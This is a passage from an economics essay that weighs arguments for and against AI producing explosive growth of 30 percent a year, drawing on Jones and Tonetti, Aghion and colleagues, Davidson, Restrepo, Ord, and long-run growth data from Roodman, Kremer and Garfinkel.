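At 0.5 the economy could grow 30 percent a year for less than nine years at best. In practice it would slow down much earlier, because growth fades as the economy approaches the ceiling. To grow 30 percent in the eighth year, it would have to raise output of everything else by 163 percent. At 0.8 the same bottleneck would allow sixteen years of explosive growth, which would leave the world 168 times as rich. Both economies have a task that nobody can automate, so such a task doesn't by itself rule out 30 percent growth, even for more than a decade.

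The formula also holds the output of the human tasks fixed, although machines would free most workers to move into those tasks. Labour earns about 65 percent of income in American business. If the remaining tasks account for 10 percent of income, and everyone could move into them and do them as well as the people already there, their output would rise 6.5-fold, and so would the ceiling. That adds about seven years of 30 percent growth at any value of *e*. For *e* = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 10 to 65. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a higher ceiling of this kind for AI research. With unlimited computing power and a tenth of research tasks left to people, research capacity could rise at most a hundredfold if *e* is 0.5.

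Seven years is an upper estimate. Programmers could learn to wait tables sooner than they could learn to perform surgery, so if the last tasks need rare skills, the extra workers will help much less.

### How well tasks substitute for each other

Nobody has measured *e* for the tasks that would remain after AI had automated the rest. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 and offer two kinds of evidence.

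The first comes from studies of capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that argues for a mean of 0.3, an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, and one of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. They treat these as upper bounds because firms replace workers with machines in new tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks themselves are. This reasoning holds if the list of tasks is fixed. But the estimates come from economies with ordinary quantities of machines and workers, while the ceiling applies to an economy where machines have become thousands of times more abundant. The formula assumes that *e* stays the same throughout that increase.

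The second is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity below 1 would produce this fall.

Computers' share did fall, but only from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, which is surprisingly little. When a dollar buys 30 percent more calculations each year, the price of computing falls about 700-fold in 25 years. If computers had kept doing the same tasks throughout, the decline in their share would imply an elasticity of about 0.94, and at that value the ceiling is too high to matter. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share should have fallen to less than 0.2 percent, so an elasticity that low fits the data only if new uses for computers kept most of the share from disappearing. They presumably did, and Jones and Tonetti's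 model explains the history this way. The decline is therefore decent evidence that *e* is below 1, but poor evidence of how far below.

Aghion and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to choose an elasticity below 1. If the elasticity in research were above 1, researchers would be dispensable, and accumulating capital would produce explosive growth even without automation. Since this has not happened, they regard the low value as the natural case. Their argument excludes values above 1 more easily than it excludes 0.8.

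### Human service and redesigned work

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. They include rewiring because it is hard for a robot, and sport because spectators want to watch a person.

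Technical progress can't remove a preference for human service, but Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference is as firm as people suppose. He imagines an AI system that performs as well as the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired. He asks whether the patient would still insist on a human therapist, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could make up for whatever a machine lacks in warmth.

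This argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well. It's weaker for sport and, I guess, for kindergartens, where a child's attachment to an adult is part of what parents pay for.

A preference can lose most of its effect without disappearing, though. If nine in ten clients accepted the machine, the human tasks' share of income would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. At *e* = 0.5, the ceiling would then rise from 10 times today's output to 100 times, enough for almost 18 years of 30 percent growth instead of 9.

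Firms can also redesign their work so that they no longer need the task. The restaurant with too few waiters could put out a buffet. Jones and Tonetti's model excludes this because its list of tasks is fixed, and every task on it must be "something that has always been done". In the model, new technology can change how people till the soil but can't make tilling unnecessary. The fixed list may therefore make the weak links look more permanent than they are. How often firms manage such redesigns is an empirical question, and a low elasticity measured over a few years could understate what firms would do over twenty years if the rewards were huge.

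### Restrepo's bottleneck work

Restrepo's paper distinguishes two kinds of work that the word "essential" tends to conflate. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the supply of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. Other work is supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can keep growing while its supply stays fixed. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design and even the work of judges.

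He then assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without bound. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would waste more and more of the computing power used elsewhere. People may keep some supplementary work permanently without slowing growth. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, and there is no singularity.

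By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. If that pace continued after the last bottleneck was gone, his result implies that the economy would grow at almost exactly the explosive threshold of 30 percent a year. Growth would be faster if machines also did the science. With the return to research of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated, computing power would need to grow only 22 percent a year for output to grow 30 percent.

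This isn't a forecast, for two reasons. First, Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, but an economy that runs on computing has to use some of its own output to produce it. Second, for physical work his "compute" includes energy, and the machines it controls must exist too. Chips have multiplied quickly while they were a small part of the economy, but that doesn't mean power stations and robots could keep up with them. Because Restrepo assumes AGI, he also assumes away the first objection of Aghion and colleagues, so his paper can't refute it. The paper does show that an economy full of human musicians and hoteliers needn't grow slowly.

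Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, revives the objection. Moravec's paradox is that some things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are hard to automate. Bara assumes that some essential physical tasks can never be automated, so labour always keeps a positive share of income. But the model combines physical and cognitive work with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so the unautomated tasks slow growth but put no ceiling on output. If physical work earns half of all income and the number of workers is constant, computing power has to grow by 69 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent.

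### Natural laws

The second objection applies even if machines do everything. Some essential task may improve only slowly because physics leaves little room for gains. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. The Colossus of 1943 made 500,000 calculations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2016 made 9 × 10^16, about 10^11 times as many. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much more efficient they can become.

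The theorem gives the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, given the temperatures it runs between. An engine that takes in heat at 600 °C and releases it at 30 °C can convert at most 65 percent. If a plant running between those temperatures converts 40 percent today, no amount of intelligence can get more than about 1.6 times as much electricity from the same heat.

This is a very strong argument against unlimited productivity but a much weaker one against 30 percent growth, because the economy can build a second power plant. Carnot's theorem limits the electricity from a tonne of fuel, but not the number of plants. Even if the machines that do a task never become more productive, doubling the number of machines can double the task's output.

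Growth in the task model can even speed up in this situation. Suppose machines do everything, and the tasks that can't improve use 10 percent of all capital. If everything else becomes free, all the capital can move into those tasks, which raises their output tenfold. At *e* = 0.5 the ceiling formula gives another factor of ten, so output per unit of capital rises a hundredfold, and the growth rate *sA* − δ rises with it. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that the economy may end up in the *AK* model if machines can do all the remaining tasks at low cost.

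The objection must therefore also assume that the economy can't quickly expand the hard-to-improve task by building more of whatever does it. There might be too little fuel, too few sites or too much waste heat, or construction might take too long. Suppose electricity is essential and its supply can't grow by more than 10 percent a year. If *e* is below 1 and the economy stops getting more efficient at using electricity, growth of the whole economy must eventually fall to 10 percent. Evidence about real power plants and mines would support this assumption in a way that the efficiency of engines doesn't.

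### How long weak links could delay an explosion

Jones and Tonetti simulate how automation might unfold over time. In their model, a firm gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine costs as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that in American business, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because the weak links would have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

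Looking ahead, they run two versions:

- If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the present trend.
- If machines everywhere start to improve as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always stay with people.

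In the second version, growth passes 30 percent a year somewhere between 2040 and 2060, in a model co-developed by Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the original objection. Jones and Tonetti call the explosion "notably slow", which it is compared with a singularity within six years. Even in the first version, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, although getting close to that rate takes more than a century. If instead 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

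The gap between the two versions comes down to a measure of feedback, which combines the effects of new ideas, automation and investment. Growth explodes if it exceeds 1. The approximate formula is

(0.5 + *x* / (1 − *e*)) / 3

where *x* is the percentage of human tasks that machines take over each year. For American business *x* is 1.7, and with *e* = 0.3 the result is just below 1. Taken at face value, the formula would pass 1 at an elasticity of only 0.32, and at 0.5 it gives 1.3. A slow explosion would then replace steady growth in the cautious version too.

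The value of *x* is no more certain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, and they warn that the numbers in their draft may change. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point lead of machines over people shrinks to 0.1 points, and the feedback measure falls to about 0.6, far below what an explosion would require.

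Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to weak links, with Jones and Tonetti as his main example. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Charles Jones and to a Jones and Tonetti scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly from automation arriving earlier than Jones allows for. The six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues also depends on fast automation. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they would need about 135 years to take over nine tenths of the work that people do now. At 20 percent a year, they would need about ten years.

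## Ideas that get harder to find, and innovators who lose their reward

Aghion and colleagues' two remaining objections concern research. Machines might take over all research and still add little to growth, because good ideas become too hard to find. They might also speed up invention so much that inventors have no time to profit from their inventions, and people stop inventing.

### When each discovery makes the next one harder

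Once machines do all the research, the yearly increase in technology, *A*, depends on the amount of capital, *K*, and on how past discoveries affect new ones. Aghion and colleagues write it as *K* × *A*^φ. Capital comes out of output, which grows with technology, so they also give a simpler version with *A* in place of *K*:

yearly increase in *A* = *A*^(1+φ)

The growth rate is this increase divided by *A*, or *A*^φ. If technology starts at *A*₀, then after *t* years

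*A*^(−φ) = *A*₀^(−φ) − φ*t*

If φ is positive, the right-hand side reaches zero at *t* = 1/(φ*A*₀^φ), which requires an infinite *A*. This is the Type II explosion of technology that improves itself. If φ is negative, the right-hand side rises in a straight line for ever. Technology keeps improving, but each improvement lowers the growth rate. Here is what happens to technology that starts out growing at 30 percent a year:

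| φ | Growth after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 120% | infinite since year 7 | infinite |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 17% | 12% | 6% |
| −2.1 | 7% | 4% | 2% |

The last row uses an estimate for the United States from Bloom and colleagues, who include Charles Jones. They measured research productivity by dividing growth by the effective number of researchers. Chipmakers, for instance, have kept doubling the density of their chips, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in that field has fallen by about 94 percent. Bloom and colleagues found a decline everywhere they looked. Davidson gives their estimate for the whole American economy, based on 80 years of data, as φ = −2.1.

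The return to research of 0.32 from the case for explosive growth is one divided by *d*, where *d* is how quickly research gets harder. For the American economy, *d* is about 3.1. Erdil and Besiroglu call this number φ, but Davidson, and Aghion and colleagues, use φ for 1 − *d*, which is −2.1. A higher φ is therefore worse for growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper but better for growth in the others.

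With *d* at 3.1, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed to keep growth steady by 2^3.1, or 8.6. If the number of machine researchers only doubles along with technology, growth falls to less than a quarter of its previous rate. To keep growth at 30 percent a year, research effort would have to rise 2.3-fold every year.

### The fishermen and the pond

Economists have two main explanations for the decline. Benjamin Jones has argued that researchers carry a growing burden of knowledge, because they have to learn more before they can add anything and each can master only a small part of what is known. The other is fishing out, meaning that people make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones.

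Aghion and colleagues point out that the burden of knowledge and the fishing out of ideas have different implications for machines. A machine that can take in far more of the existing literature than any person may escape the burden of knowledge. But fishing out would slow machines too, including self-improving ones, because better fishermen don't change "what is in the pond".

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *d*, 3.1, combines both effects because it is based only on growth and the number of researchers. In the simple equation, growth accelerates if *d* is below 1. Machines would therefore have to cut *d* by more than two thirds by avoiding the burden of knowledge, and nobody knows whether that burden accounts for so much of it.

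The supply of undiscovered ideas might also be larger than it looks. New ideas mostly come from combining old ones, and a thousand ideas can form almost 500,000 pairs, though we can't infer from that number how many pairs are useful. Aghion and colleagues, who raise the objection that ideas get harder to find, also speculate that ideas might end up easier to find because researchers could concentrate on inventing entirely new kinds of products.

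### Would steep returns stop an explosion?

Davidson accepts that the world could fully automate research without explosive growth, but he still expects explosive growth in that case. His main reason is that the equation above assumes people still make all the goods, even though machines do the research. He thinks automated researchers would soon automate production too, since working out how to automate a task is itself a research problem. Extra output would then buy more machine workers, and growth would accelerate even with φ at −2.1.

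Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of the theory. Automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore a serious problem for the claim that research alone will produce explosive growth, but a much smaller one for the argument from reinvestment. But that argument works only if automated researchers can find a way to do every essential task in production, so the objection about tasks that stay with people applies here too.

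Davidson also expects a temporary boost while research is being automated. Its size depends on how much research effort rises. At a return of 0.32, a thousandfold increase in effort would eventually make technology about nine times better than it would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to eight and a half years of growth at 30 percent.

Scientists have so far seen a much smaller increase. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner, and more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Even if AI tripled research effort throughout the economy, the level of technology would eventually rise by only about 43 percent,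 which growth of 30 percent a year would produce in a little over 16 months.

### Better returns in chips and software

The average for the economy may also be the wrong number to use. Davidson argues that what matters most is how quickly research gets harder in the fields that make AI systems cheaper and better, and there the estimates look completely different:

| Field | φ | Extra research needed after each doubling | Return to research |
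| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American economy | −2.1 | 760% | 0.32 |
| Computer hardware | 0.8 | 15% | 5 |
| Machine learning software | 0.85 | 11% | 6.7 |

Bloom and colleagues found that, over four decades, the number of researchers needed to keep doubling chip density rose 18-fold. Density doubled about 20 times in that period, so each doubling required about 15 percent more researchers than the last. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. If each doubling of chip performance also doubled the number of AI researchers those chips could run, the increase would far exceed the 15 percent needed to keep progress going.

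Faster chips help only if the AI researchers running on them can do everything that chip development requires, including experiments in factories. The figures also measure the performance of hardware and software, and when performance doubles, economic output may rise by much less. Forethought gives the software loop even odds, which is far lower than a return of 6.7 would suggest. Davidson uses the numbers only to show that a negative φ for the whole economy doesn't settle the matter.

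### How quickly AI could improve itself

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a reason to doubt the most extreme predictions. AI systems already help write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, and leading companies want them to do more of this work. But each round of improvement takes time, because people or AI systems have to design and train a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. The equation with *A*^(1+φ) leaves it out, because it treats improvement as continuous.

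A system that improves by a finite amount in each round needs infinitely many rounds to become infinitely capable. Those rounds can fit into a finite period only if their length shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

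Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite, but it still grows sixteenfold every year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity much more easily than growth of 30 percent a year.

Limits on how good AI systems can become may matter more. Ord lists several that could end self-improvement, including the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks allow, and a lack of training data in fields where much knowledge has never been written down. He thinks progress would probably accelerate as machines replace human researchers, continue for a while at a steady but much faster rate, and then level off. Nobody knows how high the plateau would be. If it came early, AI research would give the economy one large boost and then stop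 contributing to faster growth.

He also warns against reading too much into past returns. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns at every level of ability, including levels no system has reached. Estimates such as 0.8 and 0.85 are some evidence for continued acceleration, but returns could fall sharply later. Progress could still be very fast without accelerating. If AI sped up research tenfold, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace, and ten years of 3 percent growth in one year would be growth of 34 percent.

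### If successors arrive at once

The objection about creative destruction is more about who would pay to use a discovery than about what machines can discover. A firm that invents a better product can charge high prices until someone else invents an even better one. In their appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe how AI might shorten this period so much that nobody bothers to invent.

The appendix starts with an economy in which people choose between manufacturing, which pays a wage, and research, which pays only if it succeeds. A successful inventor gets a monopoly worth π/(*r* + *q*), where π is the yearly profit, *r* the interest rate and *q* the rate at which better products appear. If *r* is 5 percent and a better product appears every five years on average, the monopoly is worth four years of profit. People move into research until the expected reward matches the wage.

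Aghion and colleagues then split each innovation into two stages:

1. A new general-purpose technology arrives, as electricity once did. In the model it is a free by-product of using the previous one, and AI makes it arrive sooner.
2. People invent a product that puts the technology to use. This takes less time if more of them work on it.

After that, everyone works in manufacturing until the next general-purpose technology arrives and research resumes. Each cycle raises productivity by the same proportion, so growth depends on the combined length of the two stages. If each stage takes five years and each cycle raises productivity by 20 percent, growth is 1.8 percent a year. If AI eliminated the wait for new technologies but people still needed five years for research, growth would be 3.6 percent. To reach 30 percent, people would have to finish the research in about eight months. Human research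 therefore acts as an essential task and would limit growth even if everyone kept working.

But Aghion and colleagues make the stronger claim that as the wait for new technologies shrinks to zero, human research "obviously" shrinks to zero too, and growth stops.

This doesn't follow from their equations. In the model, a new technology does no harm to the firm selling the current product. The firm loses its monopoly only when people finish the next product. If nobody did research, the monopoly would last for ever, so research would pay extremely well. With no wait for new technologies, the equations reduce to those of the ordinary economy at the start of the appendix, where people do research. Aghion and colleagues repeat the mistake in the published chapter, and it remains in Charles Jones's later corrected copy.

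The result does hold if we also assume that the current product stops earning money as soon as the next technology appears. This could happen if machines immediately copied the product, or if buyers waited for something better. The table shows the value of a new product in years of profit, assuming a 5 percent interest rate, constant yearly profit and a human stage of five years.

| Average wait for the next technology | Value if the product sells until people finish its successor | Value if profit ends when the technology appears |
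| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 4.1 | 0.08 |
| None | 4.0 | 0 |

In the middle column, which follows the equations in the appendix, faster machines reduce the reward by 44 percent. Some people would leave research, but their departure would lengthen the life of each product and make research more attractive to those who stayed. The reward disappears only in the last column.

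### What would keep people inventing

Even with the extra premise, the result depends on a stage of innovation that only people can do. Aghion and colleagues say explosive growth becomes possible again if machines do both stages. One stage that might remain human is deciding which questions and products are worth pursuing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists research taste among the things its model does not yet include.

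For the speed-up to end growth, the machines' stage must also cost nothing. Aghion and colleagues note that if firms had to pay to speed it up, they would lose interest as human research declined, because nobody would be turning the new technologies into products. The speed-up would then stop before it ended growth. Aghion and colleagues add that very advanced AI might make new technologies almost free, in which case the problem would return.

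The people in the model also work only for private profit. If a government paid them a salary instead, it wouldn't matter to them how soon a successor appeared. The government would have good reason to pay, because later inventors build on a product that raises productivity by 20 percent, so everyone still benefits from it after its inventor stops earning. Governments already fund a great deal of basic research this way. They have less experience of developing products, the stage the model leaves to people, so public money might solve only part of the problem.

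Inventors in the model already have patents, which protect them from copies of their products but not from the better products that take away their reward. A patent broad enough to cover successors would give the first inventor a longer reward and force the next one to pay for permission. Aghion and colleagues also suggest that firms might patent less and rely on secrecy instead, because a patent has to disclose how the invention works and machines could imitate it immediately.

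Some evidence suggests that this kind of competition matters, at a much smaller scale. Aghion and colleagues cite Salomé Baslandze's work on the spread of information technology in the United States. The technology helped firms learn from one another, but it also made it easier for them to take each other's business. Baslandze found that without this second effect, American productivity growth would have accelerated much more.

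### Smaller steps instead of none

Bazzichi and colleagues reach a milder conclusion with a related model, in which firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas fails more often but brings larger improvements when it works. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms at first combine more distant ideas, because AI gives them access to unfamiliar fields. Under certain conditions, they become cautious again once automation passes a threshold, because their competitors also have AI, which shortens monopolies and makes long, risky projects unprofitable.

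Innovation continues in this model. Growth can even keep rising because small improvements arrive more often, though it slows if firms become cautious too quickly. Under one condition, society would gain if firms pursued more ambitious research than they choose to. That would be an argument for public funding of long-range projects even when private research is thriving.

The evidence on whether AI makes research more cautious is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics scientists worked on narrowed by 4.63 percent as AI spread. But Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hill and Stein (2026), who found that basic research shifted towards proteins of previously unknown structure after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither finding tests the model directly, because academic scientists compete mainly for recognition, which they can keep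 after someone improves on their work.

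## How world growth has accelerated before

The world has never sustained growth anywhere near 30 percent a year. But Davidson points out that its growth rate has risen tenfold twice, from about 0.03 percent a year in early farming societies to 0.3 percent before industry, and then to 3 percent in the twentieth century. The first increase took thousands of years and the second only a few hundred. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades.

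By contrast, output per person in the United States, usually the stand-in for the world's most advanced economy, has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. This has made the average American about 19 times richer, and the rate shows no sign of rising. Davidson thinks both trends deserve some weight, but that the steady one is a better guide to the near future. How much weight the earlier acceleration deserves depends on whether it happened and what caused it.

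### The record since 10,000 BCE

The economist David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, assembled a series of gross world product going back to the Stone Age. He describes it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). For each date he multiplies an estimate of world population by an estimate of income per person. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, which he puts at $400 a year in 1990 prices, so the early figures are mostly head counts. They give these growth rates:

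| Period | Yearly growth of world output | Years to double at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 |

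Davidson's 0.03 percent is a round number for a period in which growth varied a lot. Growth also slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE, perhaps because of the decline of Rome. It was fastest after the Second World War, in large part because poorer countries were adopting technology that richer ones already had, a source of growth that ends when they catch up.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel prize for other work, offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). It combines two old ideas. One, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population: a better plough feeds more people, their number grows until income is back at subsistence, and nobody ends up richer. The other is that people produce technology. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention, then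 twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Together these give

growth rate of population = *c* × population

where *c* is a constant. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 3,000 years, the next takes 1,500 and the one after that 750, so all the doublings together take only 6,000 years.

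Kremer tested this on population estimates from a million years ago to 1990. Population grew about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and this relationship accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The relationship no longer holds. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2019, it predicts population growth of 4 percent a year, but the actual rate was 1.1 percent.

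Kremer also tested the theory on societies that could not borrow ideas from one another. Comparing modern countries proves little, because a country with few inhabitants, such as Belgium, can be rich by using what the rest of the world invents. But at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. In a passage that Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes, Kremer ranks the Americas next, with their cities and calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. On Flinders Island the population had died out. Davidson notes that this order exactly matches the order of the regions' populations in 10,000 BCE.

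Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But larger land masses also have more kinds of climate and more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could explain both their larger populations and their more advanced technology. Later tests on smaller societies have given mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found that Pacific islands with few people had simpler fishing tools when Europeans arrived, but it also cites two earlier studies of mainland peoples that found no such link. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that more people bring more inventions, but five regions at a single date can't show whether world growth sped up smoothly as a result.

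### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

Roodman replaced population with output and let the data decide how strongly growth depends on size:

growth rate of output = *s* × (output)^*B*

Growth is steady if *B* is zero, but if *B* is positive, growth accelerates and output becomes infinite at a finite date. His preferred estimate is 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47 percent. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention affects all later growth.

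*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) traces the past acceleration of world growth to the same feedback as in the case for explosive growth, in which higher output pays for more of every input, including technology. In Roodman's example, every input doubles at the start, and output then rises fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second.

In half of David Roodman's simulations starting from 2019 output, output becomes infinite by 2047, with a statistical margin of 16 years either way. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

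People have extrapolated growth to infinity before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal output that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (recounted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like Kremer's to 2,000 years of population figures and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent a year and had halved by 2020. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the singularity for both population and the economy at 2052, give or take ten years.

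Roodman's date doesn't depend much on the least certain data. Raising or lowering all the ancient figures by as much as their uncertainty allows moves it only to 2043 or 2050. Other choices matter more. If he uses yearly data after 1950 instead of data at ten-year intervals, the date becomes 2073. If he also starts a million years ago, 98 percent of simulated histories never take off.

The bigger problem is that the curve fits recent decades badly. To check each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what should come next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above the model's predictions, but since 1990 it has been well below them.

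With his published estimates, the formula gives growth of about 7 percent a year at 2019's level of output. Actual growth that year was 2.9 percent. The 2047 date is so early in large part because the formula assumes growth is already more than twice as fast as it is. If growth started from 3 percent in 2019 and then accelerated according to the formula, it would reach 30 percent after about 54 years, in the 2070s.

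The model's median date for infinite output has also moved later as data has been added. It is 2031 when Roodman uses data only through 2000, and 2047 when he uses data through 2019.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as explode. When one of his models includes natural resources that production uses up, output takes off and then crashes.

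### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

Robin Hanson divides the same history into separate eras, each with roughly steady growth until a new way of living takes over. In a 2000 paper, he describes a hunting economy that doubled about every 250,000 years, a farming economy that doubled about every 900 years, and an industrial economy. Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* gives his doubling time for the world economy since the Second World War as 15 years.

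Hanson's account sounds less dramatic than Roodman's curve but has more extreme implications. Farming cut the doubling time by a factor of almost 280, and industry cut it by a factor of 60. Another cut by a factor of 60 would make the economy double every three months, and a cut by a factor of 280 would make it double every three weeks. Growth of 30 percent a year would be slow by comparison. But Hanson has only two transitions to extrapolate from, and they differ almost fivefold in size.

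Economists who study the Industrial Revolution mostly describe it as a single change. In a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, which Davidson summarises, land is fixed, so each extra farm worker adds less output than the last. When technology is good enough, firms switch to methods that need little land, and growth rises once. Davidson thinks such theories give less reason to expect AI to raise growth again. That seems right mathematically, since nothing in the model would cause another rise. But growth rose in this account because production stopped depending on land, which nobody could make more of, and machines that replace workers would end its dependence on another such input.

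The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the old data can support any smooth curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. The archaeological data he considers more reliable are slightly at odds with steady acceleration. He also thinks Kremer overstates how much inventions contributed to growth before industrialization.

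The early acceleration in Roodman's population figures depends on the estimate for 1 CE. With his estimate of 168 million people, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064 percent a year from then until 1500. If 252 million people were alive in 1 CE instead, the rates would be 0.041 and 0.037 percent, and the acceleration would disappear. An error of that size is possible, because the source Roodman uses for uncertainty gives a margin of 75 percent either way at that date.

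Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the same point about 1 CE in a reply to Garfinkel, and largely conceded that the figures between then and 1500 are too noisy to use. He still prefers continuous acceleration because growth clearly sped up over several centuries after 1500, the only period whose data Garfinkel trusts, and because a theory of three separate eras needs more adjustable numbers to fit the same history. The table above also shows growth speeding up over those centuries. But a sudden change can look gradual in world totals if it starts in one country and takes 200 years to spread, as industry did.

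In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rose in exact proportion to output, which is Kremer's version, where *B* equals 1, even though growth accelerates for any *B* above zero. He also complains that hardly anyone in this debate states what data would count against their favourite curve. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that growth rose in jumps, and that the jumps are over. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous.

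Garfinkel seems to be right about the ancient data. Between about 5000 BCE and 1500, growth might have risen steadily, jumped, or fluctuated below some ceiling. But his criticism doesn't affect the largest change, a rise from a fraction of a percent to about 3 percent a year within three centuries, because nobody seriously disputes the data for that period.

### Falling birth rates and scarcer ideas

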